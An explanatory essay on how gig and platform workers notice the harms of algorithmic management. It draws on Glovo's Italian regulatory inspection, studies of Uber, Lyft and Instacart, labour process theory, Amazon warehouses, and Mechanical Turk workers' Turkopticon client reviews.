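# How gig and platform workers notice the harms of algorithmic management first

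## Algorithmic management, and what it means to notice a harm first

A digital labour platform is a company that uses an app or website to match workers with paid tasks and organise the work. Uber and Lyft do this for car rides, Glovo for deliveries, and Upwork for freelance office work. People who work through them may rarely deal with a human boss. Software assigns the tasks, sets the pay, monitors the work, scores the workers and sometimes dismisses them. This is usually called algorithmic management. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), a law on platform work, defines a company as a digital labour platform only if it uses automated monitoring or decision-making systems.

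Sociologists have older theories of how employers control work through technology, but the term "algorithmic management" comes from a study of Uber and Lyft drivers in the United States. *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015) used it for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them. The apps assigned rides, showed drivers a live map of areas where high demand had raised prices, and evaluated drivers by passengers' star ratings and the share of ride requests each driver accepted. This let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of people. The evidence was fairly thin. It came from interviews with 21 drivers, 19 of them part-timers, and 12 passengers, plus 260 forum posts and company texts, which is enough to learn how drivers reasoned about the software but not how common their experiences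 were.

Estimates of how many people work this way in the European Union vary widely. The Council of the EU's *Five key questions about platform workers in the EU* gives a figure of 28.3 million for 2022, about as many as work in manufacturing, and a forecast of 43 million for 2025. The European Labour Authority's *Undeclared work and bogus self-employment in the platform economy* dates the 28 million to 2021. Representative surveys find far fewer. According to *Online platform work in the European Union*, a 2026 report by Eurofound, the EU's agency for living and working conditions, they consistently put platform work at 2–5% of EU employment. In a 2022 pilot survey by the EU's statistical office, 3% of people aged 15 to 64 had done some platform work in the previous year. A 2024–2025 survey found 2.7% with any platform income, and platform work was the main job for only about a fifth of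 platform workers. Manufacturing employs far more than 5% of the EU's workers, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same group. The surveys seem more reliable, and the recent ones show no sign of a jump to 43 million.

### One delivery order, step by step

Glovo's Italian business is a useful example of how the software works because a regulator has inspected it. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, inspected Foodinho, the company that runs Glovo there, between December 2022 and July 2023. The inspection followed newspaper reports that the account of a courier who had died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence had been disconnected. The Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) presents the results.

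Glovo couriers booked their working slots days in advance. The company released slots every Monday and Thursday at 4 p.m., and couriers with a higher "excellence score" booked first. The score covered the last 28 days of use. In Florence, 45% of it came from the number of orders delivered, 33% from customer feedback, 17% from work in the busiest hours (mostly weekend dinners) and 5% from turning up for booked slots. The weights differed in other cities. The software also rescaled each score against the whole city's fleet, so if the lowest score in town was 4 and the highest 5, the 4 became a 0. A courier's score could therefore drop because other couriers had improved. In Rome and Milan some slots filled up every day, so a low score could mean no work in those hours. A rating is any score of this kind, which is based on customer reviews or recorded behaviour and affects what work a person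 gets or whether their account stays open.

When a customer orders dinner, the software picks a courier. Foodinho told the authority in December 2022 that the software used five inputs: the courier's vehicle, the courier's position, the distance to the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and the battery level of the courier's phone. In July 2023 inspectors heard a longer list, which included other orders from the same shop and the amount of cash the courier was carrying. Couriers could see an order arrive, but not why it went to them instead of someone else waiting nearby. New couriers got a video about the excellence score, but from August 2022 to May 2023 Foodinho issued no notice about its automated systems as a whole, though Italian law required one. The first notice it then wrote left out how the systems worked.

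Couriers could refuse orders, and Foodinho told the authority that refusals never led to deactivation or affected a courier's score or chance of getting orders. Deactivation is the temporary or permanent closing of a worker's account, which ends the income earned through it. But the company's own training slides described cancelling a courier's booking for any slot in which the courier refused every order, and its operators had logged "REASSIGNMENTS" as a reason for deactivating couriers.

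During the delivery, staff and more than 200 call-centre agents at two contractors could follow couriers on a live map fed by the phone's GPS. Foodinho's privacy notice described tracking only during delivery work, but inspectors found that it continued with the app in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when the courier had not opened the app. *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*, published by the European digital rights network EDRi, describes how an analysis of network traffic revealed that couriers' movements were being shared with undisclosed third parties, which couriers could not have seen on their screens.

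According to Foodinho, the location records were also used to calculate earnings. Pay rules can differ greatly between platforms. When Lee and colleagues did their study, Uber and Lyft drivers kept 80% of each fare and the platform took 20%, which a driver could easily check. Under dynamic pay, the company sets the amount for each job with an undisclosed formula instead of publishing a rate for time and distance. A worker who earns less than last week then has no rate to check the payment against.

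After a delivery, the customer could tap a thumbs up or a thumbs down. In Florence, these ratings determined a third of the score. Couriers could see their ratings but could not link them to a customer or an order, and they could object only by sending a general complaint to the support team. The authority thought it was at least extremely difficult to contest a rating without knowing which delivery it was about.

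Foodinho's system blocked couriers' accounts automatically for reasons such as an expired document, too much cash in hand or a missed training course. In 2022 it recorded 53,861 blocks and 6,369 deactivations, against 36,545 couriers active that year. Blocked couriers received an email explaining how to regain access. Foodinho admitted that bugs had made its face-recognition check close by itself, that the system had counted these closures as failed checks, and that this could have led to unjustified blocks. It suspended the check in July 2022. A courier blocked because of the bug would have seen much the same thing as one who had really failed the check.

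### From a bad outcome to a change

Harm identification has four steps. Workers notice something that looks wrong, pool their reports, and check (or get somebody else to check) whether the pattern is real and what causes it. Then a company, a court or a regulator acts. A complaint can stall at any step.

Workers are well placed to notice harms first. A wrong decision affects their income at once, while a manager might see it months later as a small change in an average, if at all. Workers also use the system many times a day and watch it closely. One driver in the 2015 study tracked the other cars on the map. When a request came in from more than ten minutes away, even though three cars were right next to the passenger, the driver concluded that the GPS had gone wrong and rejected the ride.

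Lee and colleagues learned that ride assignment depended not only on distance but also on passenger and driver ratings and how long a driver had been logged in. One driver knew that Lyft searched a wider area the longer a driver waited, and switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Other Lyft drivers, who did not know this, blamed system errors or assumed that drivers with higher ratings got priority. They had noticed something real but explained it wrongly. Drivers also believed that passengers rated them as strictly as they would a film or a restaurant, but most of the passengers interviewed said they were more lenient with drivers. The basic limit on what workers can report is that each sees only one account and cannot see the rule behind it.

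Pooling what they know helps drivers with some of this. Every driver in the study named online forums as a main source of knowledge. A new driver who asked how to raise a 4.63 rating got about 50 comments within two hours, full of practical advice, and people who asked such questions often came back to say the advice had worked. A driver whom the app had sent across the city when other cars were closer got sympathy and jokes but no explanation. The forum could supply an answer when a member already had it, but nobody there knew how the app assigned drivers, and more complaints would not have changed that.

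Checking requires records, and the company holds most of them. *FairFare*, a 2025 paper about a tool for collecting drivers' trip data, reports that auditors often depend on companies for historical data, and that platforms have been raising the cost of access and banning researchers' accounts. It describes a way around this, in which drivers donate their own data. Other researchers have used platform exports, browser extensions and screenshots. A worker audit is a study of a platform's software that uses records workers collect or obtain and share.

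In the EU and the UK, workers can also force the company to hand over records by making a data access request. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that the UK kept in its own version after Brexit, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them. A request is usually free, and the company usually has a month to answer. If the company makes solely automated decisions about the person, it must also give them meaningful information about the logic involved. Each response covers one person, so a single request rarely establishes whether a pattern exists. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an audit of Uber, addressed this by combining the results of many drivers' requests over a two-year project, and based its questions on what drivers and organisers suspected.

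Article 22 of the GDPR matters more for the last step because it gives workers safeguards they can demand. It restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and that no human has meaningfully reviewed. A company may still make such decisions if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person get a human to step in, give their own view and contest the decision. The Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* describes how the rule was applied in 2021. The authority accepted that Foodinho's automated scoring and order assignment were necessary for its contracts with couriers, but still found a violation because those safeguards were missing. The €2.6 million fine also covered other breaches.

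Most of the argument is over the word "meaningfully". Under the European guidelines that the Garante applied, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token check does not count. Foodinho submitted an expert report to show that people were involved, but it did not persuade the Garante. It documented 198 manual changes in seven days across all of Italy, far too few for a system managing thousands of couriers. For deactivations, the expert's database search returned only records with an operator's email address, so it could not have found a deactivation the system made on its own.

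These rules may change. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus, and EDRi (2026) objects that Article 22 would stop being a prohibition with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026. They will next negotiate with the European Parliament. The Commission's proposal would weaken the data rights of every worker in the EU, according to a European Trade Union Institute study covered in Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026).

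### What "first" can mean

The claim that workers noticed a harm first can mean that they knew about it before the company did, before the company admitted it, or before any regulator or researcher had documented it. People tend to treat these claims as the same, but they need quite different evidence.

A company may already hold the data about a harm when a worker first complains of it. If one of the Glovo couriers who refused orders had lost access in 2022 and complained that refusing was the reason, the complaint would have come two years before the regulator's decision and before any admission by Foodinho, which was still denying the link. But the reason was already recorded in plain text in Foodinho's database, and the operator who entered it already knew.

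A company can hold data about its workers without being aware of it. Inspectors at Foodinho also found a second score, labelled "rating", which the system attached to every courier in Italy although the business model it belonged to did not operate there. The score had been fixed at 4.5 for everyone since 2021. According to the authority, Foodinho learned of it only through the July 2023 inspection, which followed a report to the authority about how the app handled couriers' data.

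Three dates matter in each case below: the first worker complaint, the first outside confirmation, and the first change the company made. The complaint date is the earliest on record, though workers may well have complained in private chats months before. There is no matching date for when the company first knew of the harm. That information emerges, if at all, from court files, inspections or the company's own statements.

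## The sociology of control through software

### Control before the apps

Sociologists studied how employers control work long before platform work existed. An employer who pays for eight hours of a worker's time still has to turn those hours into output, and the worker may disagree about how hard to work. Labour process theory is the branch of sociology that deals with this conflict. Three books from the 1970s supply most of the ideas that researchers now apply to platforms.

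Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) describes how managers separate planning from doing. They take over the thinking in a job, cut the rest into small steps and give each worker a step or two. The workers then need less skill, so they are easier to replace. They also know less about the whole process, so they may know only that a job went wrong, while the person who planned it can often explain why.

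Richard Edwards, in *Contested Terrain* (1979), split control into direction (what to do, in what order and how fast), evaluation and discipline. Under simple control, a boss does all three in person and can be arbitrary. Technical control builds control into the machinery. On an assembly line, the belt sets the pace, workers can't leave their places to chat, and they obey because others are waiting outside for their jobs. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules, job descriptions and promotions. Edwards held that workers always push back, so control is never total. Griesbach, Reich and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*, note that Edwards already expected the computer to replace the assembly line as the main technology for directing and evaluating workers.

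Michael Burawoy worked in a factory and asked why people there tried so hard. Workers had turned beating the production quota into a game they called "making out". *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports that Burawoy thought neither threats nor extra pay could explain how absorbed they were in it. Winning relieved the tedium and felt good, and it also raised the company's output. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy argued that having choices, even very narrow ones, leads workers to go along with the arrangement. His argument is a problem for the idea that workers notice harms first, because workers who are busy beating the quota have less reason to ask how the company set it.

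### Uber and the information drivers lacked

The best-known early study of how platforms use information to control workers is *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), which examined Uber drivers. Rosenblat and Stark followed five online driver forums from December 2014 to September 2015, collected about 1,350 items, including posts and drivers' emails with Uber's support staff, and interviewed seven drivers in depth. They warned that forum users may be more opinionated than other drivers, or may have gone online because something had already gone wrong. The study can therefore show what the app could do to a driver, but not how often this happened.

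Rosenblat and Stark's main claim is that Uber controlled drivers by knowing things drivers didn't. A driver had about 15 seconds to accept a ride request and could not see the destination or the fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and at least 20% of the rest, which left the driver no more than $3.20 before fuel and other costs. One driver in Raleigh said a request could mean driving 15 minutes to take somebody half a mile. Drivers who cancelled unprofitable trips risked deactivation. Rosenblat and Stark acknowledge that hiding destinations can stop drivers from turning people down because of where they want to go.

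Surge pricing, Uber's name for the raised fares in busy areas, caused even more argument. Drivers would head for the surging areas on the map, but the price depended on where the passenger was, so a driver in an area with fares at 3.5 times the normal rate could get a request from a neighboring area at 1.5 times. Sometimes so many drivers turned up that the surge ended. Uber also worded its forecasts of high demand much like its notices of measured demand, so drivers could easily confuse the two. When a forecast "biggest night of the year" turned out to be slow, a driver asked support why Uber had sent the message. Support replied that the forecast relied on data from previous years and would never be completely accurate.

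Drivers had few ways to pursue a question. Uber communicated almost entirely by email and text, and its support staff usually sent template answers. Some of the staff were contractors in the Philippines. Drivers called the staff "Uber's robots" and wrote "escalate to manager" in their messages, hoping a supervisor would read them. Uber said it was a technology company whose software connected drivers with passengers, and its founder said the market set the prices. Rosenblat and Stark thought most reasonable observers would see a managed workforce.

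### Six mechanisms

Four years later, in *Algorithms at Work*, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020) tried to describe in general what software adds to older forms of control. They reviewed other people's research from several disciplines and did no fieldwork of their own. They divided each of Edwards's three functions into two mechanisms.

Employers direct workers by restricting and recommending. Restricting means the software shows workers only some information or allows only some actions. On Upwork, for example, a chatbot warned freelancers and clients against taking their business elsewhere when one of them typed a word such as "Skype" or "phone". Recommending means steering workers towards the choice the company prefers. Uber and Lyft both lined up a driver's next ride before the current one ended. Drivers could pause this feature, but it started again once they logged back in and accepted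 another ride.

Employers evaluate workers by recording and rating what they do. Uber recorded how drivers braked and accelerated, and used the data to judge who was driving erratically and might need a rest. Care.com, a site for finding carers, labelled workers "CarePro" and displayed their profiles more prominently if they kept a high star rating and answered 75% of messages within 24 hours.

Platforms discipline workers by replacing and rewarding them. Upwork closed the accounts of some freelancers who regularly submitted proposals but never won a project. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, most tasks paid about $1–2 an hour, but a few paid as much as $10–20 and disappeared quickly. Workers could pass up the ordinary tasks and gamble on finding a better one, a game similar to the one Burawoy's machinists played.

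Workers notice some of these mechanisms much more easily than others. A worker whose account is closed will know it, but a carer whose profile has slipped down the list may just see a quiet month, and a courier can't complain about a shift that the app never displayed. A count of complaints will therefore probably overstate the problems caused by replacing workers and understate those caused by restricting what they see.

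Kellogg and colleagues also list ways they think algorithmic control differs from Edwards's types. The software can record far more than a supervisor could, including speech and body movements. It responds immediately and to each worker individually, whereas piece rates in older factories changed every couple of months and applied to everyone on the job. Customers supply much of the data. The rules are opaque because companies keep them secret, most workers lack the technical knowledge to understand them, and even specialists can't fully explain what some machine-learning systems do. Workers may also have no human manager to appeal to.

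The change from shared rates to individual ones probably matters most for noticing harm. Machinists on the same piece rate could compare payslips and spot a mistake, but drivers who receive different offers can't tell whether the difference comes from an error, a policy or the traffic. Kellogg and colleagues argue that personalised rewards and penalties also make it harder for workers to resist by organising and sharing tactics.

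*Freedom under algorithms* (2025), a theoretical article, argues that people can't choose freely unless they can reasonably foresee the results of their choices. Employees learn to predict a human boss through ordinary social contact, which software doesn't offer. The argument is fair, but it makes human bosses sound more predictable than they often are. Under what Edwards called simple control, bosses supervised workers in person and were still arbitrary.

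### Despotism at Instacart

Griesbach and colleagues studied whether food delivery platforms control their workers to the same degree. Between October 2018 and February 2019 they surveyed 955 delivery workers in the United States and interviewed 55 of them for about an hour each. They recruited 664 through Facebook advertisements and the other 291 through Facebook groups for delivery workers. The sample isn't random, and the researchers expected it to include people more attached to the work than most.

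They singled out Instacart, the largest grocery delivery platform, for what they called "algorithmic despotism". The 534 respondents who worked mainly for Instacart earned about the same per hour, including tips, as the 421 who worked mainly for other platforms ($13.09 against $13.51). Yet Instacart workers rated their app's fairness to them at 3.4 on average on a seven-point scale, while the others rated theirs at 5.0. Instacart workers also reported spending more of their working time waiting for jobs (20% against 13%) and were more willing to work with a fever.

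Hourly pay is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but the groups did differ in other ways. Instacart respondents worked about 32 hours a week, compared with 24 for the rest, and 85% of them were women, compared with 60%. The interviews help address these differences between groups, because interviewees who had worked for several platforms described the same contrasts from their own experience as people who had worked for only one.

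The word "despotism" comes from Burawoy, who used it for the arbitrary rule of foremen that came before the game of making out. Algorithms follow rules, but a worker who can't see those rules may find an algorithm's decisions about jobs and pay as arbitrary as a moody foreman's. Griesbach and colleagues conclude that the line between Edwards's technical and simple control blurs on these platforms.

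Online freelancers generally have more say than couriers over which tasks they take, but Wood, Graham, Lehdonvirta and Hjorth (2019) found that some platforms used software to keep freelancers with low ratings away from jobs. Freelancers could have a lot of flexibility, autonomy and variety in their tasks and still end up with low pay, isolation, irregular hours and exhaustion. This combination makes the harm difficult to notice, because exhausted freelancers who chose their own hours may well blame those choices and overlook the ranking that made it risky to turn work down.

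### How opacity makes workers investigate

Platform workers play games much as Burawoy's machinists did, but they often don't know the rules and have to work them out as they play. Some Uber drivers in the 2016 study experimented with surge pricing and learned when a surge was likely to last and whether it was worth the trip. They passed on what they learned, and "don't chase the surge" became standard advice to newcomers.

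Drivers also kept their own records. One driver near Austin, Texas, found that Uber had cut the pay for a trip roughly in half because the passenger had complained about an inefficient route. The driver sent Uber dash-cam footage of the passenger giving turn-by-turn directions, and Uber restored the money. Others logged their trips by hand or with an app. Such records work well for disputing a single fare, but much less well for challenging a pay formula. When Uber cut its rates and showed drivers graphs of hourly earnings rising by 25%, drivers called it "Uber math", but a driver's own log couldn't show what other drivers were earning.

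Experimenting with the system could be risky for workers because it can look a lot like cheating. In September 2014, Uber's support staff emailed a driver because a passenger suspected the driver of cancelling a trip to wait for higher fares, and warned that more complaints like this could lead to deactivation.

Food couriers also form theories about the algorithm. Heiland (2025), discussed in *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026), found that some couriers see it as flawed but neutral, while others see it as a tool of control and distrust the company's motives. The same person can hold both views, but they lead to different complaints. A courier who believes in glitches will report a bug, while one who believes in control will accuse the company of having a policy. Either can be wrong, as the Lyft drivers who blamed system errors were.

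Much of what workers learn never becomes a complaint. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) examines covert resistance, meaning things workers do to get around a company's control without being caught. Cameron and Rahman drew on 189 interviews and spent three years as participant observers, working and buying services on two of the largest platforms. They call these RideHail, which assigns rides to drivers, and FindWork, where clients hire freelancers. They found that workers have the most room for covert resistance before a task starts, when customers can do little to monitor them. Workers have less room during the task and less still afterwards.

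The earlier research they review describes ride-hailing drivers who paid friends and relatives to request rides from them, which raised the drivers' acceptance rates. It also describes Amazon delivery drivers who hung their phones in trees near distribution centres so that the software would register them as closer than they were. These drivers had obviously noticed that distance counted, but they couldn't report it without risking the trick, which worked only if the company didn't find out. Freelancers on FindWork also held back what they knew. They could rate their clients after a project, but they told the researchers that they always gave perfect scores because they wanted future clients to think them easy to work with. Their scores therefore couldn't be used to identify abusive clients.

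In *Resilience through resistance*, Williams and Rani (2026) offer an explanation of when workers start to resist. Both work at the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations labour agency, and they combine about a decade of academic research with ILO surveys from 2017 to 2023. In their account, platforms first attract workers with bonuses and flexible hours, often paid for by investors, then cut the bonuses and tighten the software's control once workers depend on the platform. They cite research on beauty workers in India who left traditional parlours because they expected technology to be fairer, and then lost much of their flexibility.

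If this is right, the workers best placed to notice are those who joined early, because they can compare the old terms with the new ones. The account seems to fit some platforms better than others, since it depends on a platform having won enough of the market to stop competing for workers.

The ILO surveys also found that 19% of taxi drivers and 15% of delivery workers on platforms for local work had experienced deactivation. On microtask platforms such as Mechanical Turk, 86% of workers had had work rejected, compared with 34% on freelance platforms. Many thought the rejections were unjustified. Because these are workers' own answers, they show that the experience is widespread but not how many of the decisions were wrong. Williams and Rani find that workers face serious obstacles to formal resistance and often resist informally instead, usually meeting on social media.

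### How much the software matters

Kusk and Bossen studied couriers for the food delivery company Wolt and found what they called "lenient algorithmic management" rather than despotism. According to Cheon and Erickson's summary, couriers made the most of the system by adjusting which tasks they did, when they worked and what vehicle they used, but even under this mild regime they depended on networks of other workers for the know-how.

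Companies can also set up similar work in different ways. Kellogg and colleagues describe Lehdonvirta's (2018) comparison of platforms for small online tasks. On Mechanical Turk, workers competed for tasks and felt they had to be constantly available. CloudFactory ran its work more like an assembly line, which reduced the competition and let people choose their hours more freely. One would expect nearly the opposite from Braverman, who saw the assembly line as the problem. The comparison also means that harsh conditions on one platform aren't an unavoidable result of using software. Kellogg and colleagues point to studies in which some workers valued the flexibility, and they say research on discriminatory recommendations often doesn't compare them with earlier human decisions.

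van Doorn (2024), in *The contingencies of platform power and risk management in the gig economy*, has a more basic objection. In a five-year project on food delivery and domestic cleaning in Amsterdam, Berlin and New York, van Doorn concluded that researchers who treat algorithmic management as the main source of insecurity miss a lot of what shapes gig workers' lives. Two people can work under the same software and face very different dangers, depending on their savings, family, debts, immigration status and other work. For nearly all of them, the platform reduces some risks and creates others. A migrant whom no other employer will hire may find it a lifeline, for instance, and may be ruined by losing the account.

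van Doorn doesn't deny that the software controls people. The point is that the size of a harm depends on more than what the software did, and this has consequences for who speaks up. The research disagrees about the effect of dependence. van Doorn discusses a study by Schor and colleagues (2023), who found that workers who challenged the risks of platform work tended to be those who depended more on the earnings. But Dasgupta and colleagues describe other studies in which workers who were frustrated with the software did nothing, often because they depended on the income and feared sanctions. Both could be true. Dependence gives people more reason to object and also more to lose, and which matters more may vary with how easily the company can identify and punish a complainer. In any case it would be a mistake to read silence on a platform as contentment.

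Nearly all of this research relies on workers' accounts. Dasgupta and colleagues instead studied how platforms respond when workers try to outwit the software, through 37 interviews with 17 managers who had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. The managers described a cycle in which the company notices what workers are doing, decides what it means and then acts, often by changing the system. The researchers conclude that workers can end up helping to build the controls they are trying to escape, and that their room for manoeuvre may shrink over time. Interviews with 17 managers from one industry can't establish how often this happens, and managers have their own reasons for describing their companies as alert, but the study provides some of the only direct evidence of what the companies see.

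Workarounds also complicate the question of who notices first. Some couriers, for example, fake their GPS position to avoid penalties for working outside their delivery zone. A company that catches them learns that its location check can be fooled. It won't necessarily learn why couriers wanted to leave the zone, which a formal complaint would have put in writing. If the company only fixes the check, the couriers still have the original problem and no workaround.

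### Beyond platforms

Cheon and Erickson point out that most algorithms that employers use outside platform work help employees make decisions. Judges get forecasts of whether a defendant will reoffend, and journalists get live figures on who is reading their articles. The main exceptions are call centres and warehouses, where the software measures the workers themselves.

Having human managers doesn't guarantee that workers will be heard. Kellogg and colleagues describe a telecommunications company that gave its salespeople software recommending which customers to approach. The salespeople couldn't see what the recommendations were based on, and the recommendations often clashed with their own judgement. They worked on commission, so bad advice would cost them money. They pretended to follow it, then came into conflict with management, and the company eventually fired many of them. Platform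 workers face similar conflicts, but without bosses they can talk to.

Cheon and Erickson spent two years studying Amazon's fulfilment centres, following workers' online communities and interviewing 16 workers. Amazon tracks labour there through handheld devices and barcodes on products and workers' badges, and compares each person with a required rate. The tracked work didn't always match the actual work, and a human had to sort out the difference. Warehouse workers notice such errors for the same reason couriers do: they know what they did that day. But a warehouse has managers on site who can correct the record. Those managers also use the scores to discipline people, so workers may not feel entirely safe asking for a correction.

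Workers in the study had "tricks" for dealing with the tracking system. Cheon and Erickson interpret these through Burawoy's idea of the work game, and argue that a trick can be both resistance and consent. This seems a better description than resistance alone, because workers who find a way to produce acceptable numbers protect themselves but also make the system look fine to managers who might otherwise have asked questions.

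The larger difference between conventional employers and platforms may be in how they handle complaints. Dasgupta and colleagues list the systems that conventional employers have developed over decades, including grievance procedures, mediation, staff surveys and checks on absences and resignations for signs of trouble. However, employers designed most of these systems for their core full-time staff and often left out part-time, temporary and contract workers. A temporary warehouse worker may therefore be in much the same position as a courier, even with a supervisor a few metres away.

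## Amazon Mechanical Turk: workers who rated their clients

On Amazon Mechanical Turk, businesses and researchers paid strangers small sums for jobs such as typing out a receipt or labelling a photo. The site opened in November 2005 and closed on 30 September 2026. Amazon first built it for its own staff, because software couldn't reliably spot when two sellers had listed the same product, and later opened it to outsiders, who could post tasks or be paid to do them. In 2011 the company reported more than 500,000 registered workers, but researchers put the number of active ones closer to 50,000.

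The clients, whom Amazon called requesters, could refuse to pay for finished work and still keep it.

### How a rejection worked

A client posted a batch of tasks with a price for each. Workers chose tasks from a list and submitted the results, and the client had up to 30 days to approve or reject each result before the system approved it automatically. Silberman and Irani describe the rules in *Operating an employer reputation system* (2016). Amazon's terms required clients to pay for work done to their "reasonable satisfaction", which the terms didn't define, and Amazon declined to get involved in disputes. Clients had to give a reason for a rejection, but the form accepted "X" or a full stop. Rejecting a task saved the client both the price and Amazon's fee.

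Clients often let software decide whom to pay. A program might send the same photo to two workers and pay both if their answers matched. If they didn't, it sent the photo to a third worker and paid only the two who agreed, even if the other worker was right. One client said that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had paid. The head of another firm said that a burst of complaints about one task might lead the firm to revise its program, but that it rarely reversed past decisions. Complaints therefore helped some clients find their errors, but the workers who had complained mostly stayed unpaid.

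Each rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, the share of submitted tasks that clients had approved. Clients could set a minimum approval rate for a task, and workers below it couldn't take the task.

Suppose a worker has 1,368 approved tasks and no rejections, and then does 57 tasks for one client, who rejects them all. The worker's approval rate drops from 100% to 1,368 out of 1,425, or 96%. If the better tasks require 99%, the worker can no longer take them. To get back to 99%, the worker needs 99 approvals for each of the 57 rejections, or 5,643 in total, which is 4,275 more than they have. At a minute per task, that is about 71 hours of whatever work is still open to someone at 96%. The same 57 rejections would only lower the rate of a veteran with 100,000 approved tasks to 99.94%.

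The 57 rejections come from a real account in Turkopticon's *Managed by code* (2023), a report that Mechanical Turk workers wrote with academics. That worker's approval rate fell to 96%, and they expected to need about 5,000 more tasks to recover, which is about right if they already had a few rejections. Another worker, a day into the job and with at most eight rejections, expected to need 7,000 or 8,000 approvals to reach 99%. They actually needed no more than 792, so they had noticed a real harm but overestimated it about tenfold.

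### Reviews next to the task list

In 2008 Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, two researchers in California, posted a task on Mechanical Turk that paid workers to say what a workers' bill of rights should contain. They reported in *Turkopticon* (2013) that 67 people answered, of whom 35 felt that clients regularly rejected their work unfairly or arbitrarily, 26 wanted faster payment, and 8 complained that clients and Amazon didn't respond to their concerns. The researchers had chosen a provocative question to draw out strong answers, so the numbers can't show how common unfair rejection was.

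They then built Turkopticon, which went live in January 2009. The name plays on the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard may be watching them, and they hoped that clients who might be watched would behave better too. Workers scored clients from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- communicativity, or how well the client answered messages
- generosity, or how well the client paid for the time a task took
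- fairness in approving or rejecting work
- promptness in approving work and paying for it.

Reviewers also had to write a comment. A browser extension put a small button beside each client's name in the task list, and pointing at the button showed the client's average scores and a link to the full reviews. Workers could check a client before starting a task, which mattered because they could do little afterwards.

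Turkopticon needed reviews to be useful, so Dolores Labs, a large client, paid workers to write the first 300. One of the company's founders thought it was among the better clients and would benefit. The company later renamed itself CrowdFlower, became known for uniformly low pay, and received more low ratings on Turkopticon than any other client.

By January 2016 about 35,000 people had the extension, and users had posted 290,000 reviews of 42,000 clients. In a typical month, only about 1,000 workers posted anything, and most of them posted a single review.

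### Quarrels, fakes and threats

Reviewers disagreed about what the scores meant. A task that worked out to $2 an hour could seem generous to a worker in India and insulting to one in the United States. In 2013 an angry user complained on Reddit that top marks for tasks paying $1 an hour made the averages useless at a glance. Turkopticon's second version later replaced the scores with factual questions, largely to reduce these arguments. This made reviews easier to compare, because readers could calculate an hourly wage from a task's price and completion time.

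Some clients tried to write glowing reviews of themselves. After two years without moderation, Irani and Silberman invited the most prolific reviewers to become moderators and posted their names on a worker forum for a week in case anyone objected. Any user could flag a review, but it disappeared only if a moderator flagged it too. Irani and Silberman decided against letting users vote on reviews, because clients could have opened accounts or hired Mechanical Turk workers to vote down criticism.

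To protect reviewers from retaliation, the site partly hid their email addresses. It linked each disguised address to everything that person had written, so that readers could judge whether to trust them. The protection was imperfect. Irani (2025), in a later chapter also titled *Turkopticon*, quotes a worker's account of a client who discovered a reviewer's real name and threatened to report the reviewer to the police for harassment. The reviewer had left bad reviews and contacted the ethics board at the client's institution.

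Workers could be unfair as well. Academic clients often used a "block" to stop people from taking the same survey twice, and Amazon sometimes automatically emailed the blocked worker to warn that further blocks could lead to suspension. Some workers took the block as an accusation and urged others on Turkopticon to harass the client. The block did put their accounts at risk, but the client had not meant to accuse them of anything.

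### Did the warnings predict anything?

Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, tested whether the reviews matched what clients did. One research assistant, who could see clients' Turkopticon ratings, picked tasks in random order from clients with good ratings, bad ratings and no ratings. A second assistant did the tasks as carefully as possible without seeing the ratings, so differences in effort couldn't explain differences in how clients treated the worker. A program recorded when clients paid for or rejected the work.

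| | Good ratings | No ratings | Bad ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks submitted | 223 | 164 | 211 |
| Rejected | 3 (1.3%) | 7 (4.3%) | 15 (7.1%) |
| Average days until a decision | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Average advertised price per task | $0.28 | $0.16 | $0.28 |
| Actual pay per hour | $2.83 | $1.96 | $1.99 |

Clients with good and bad ratings advertised the same price, so workers couldn't tell them apart by advertised pay. But workers earned about 40% more per hour from well-rated clients. This is strong evidence that the reviews were informative, even though anonymous volunteers wrote them and nobody verified them. It's also a little surprising, because each client had a limited number of tasks, and praising a good client invited other workers to take them.

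Bad ratings were less precise than good ones. Badly rated clients took longer to decide than unrated ones, but the differences in rejections and hourly pay were small enough to be due to chance. A worker who chose unrated clients over badly rated ones might have gained almost nothing. Even the badly rated clients paid for 93% of the tasks. The audit classed only about half of the reviewed clients as good or bad, so its findings don't cover those in the middle.

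Only about a fifth of the gap in hourly pay came from rejections. The rest arose because tasks for badly rated clients took much longer. Workers in the 2008 survey had complained most about rejection, which they could see immediately on their records, and much less about low pay. Yet the slow tasks cost workers more in lost wages. Benson and colleagues point out, however, that their calculation leaves out the damage to a worker's approval rate, which could cost the worker more than the unpaid task.

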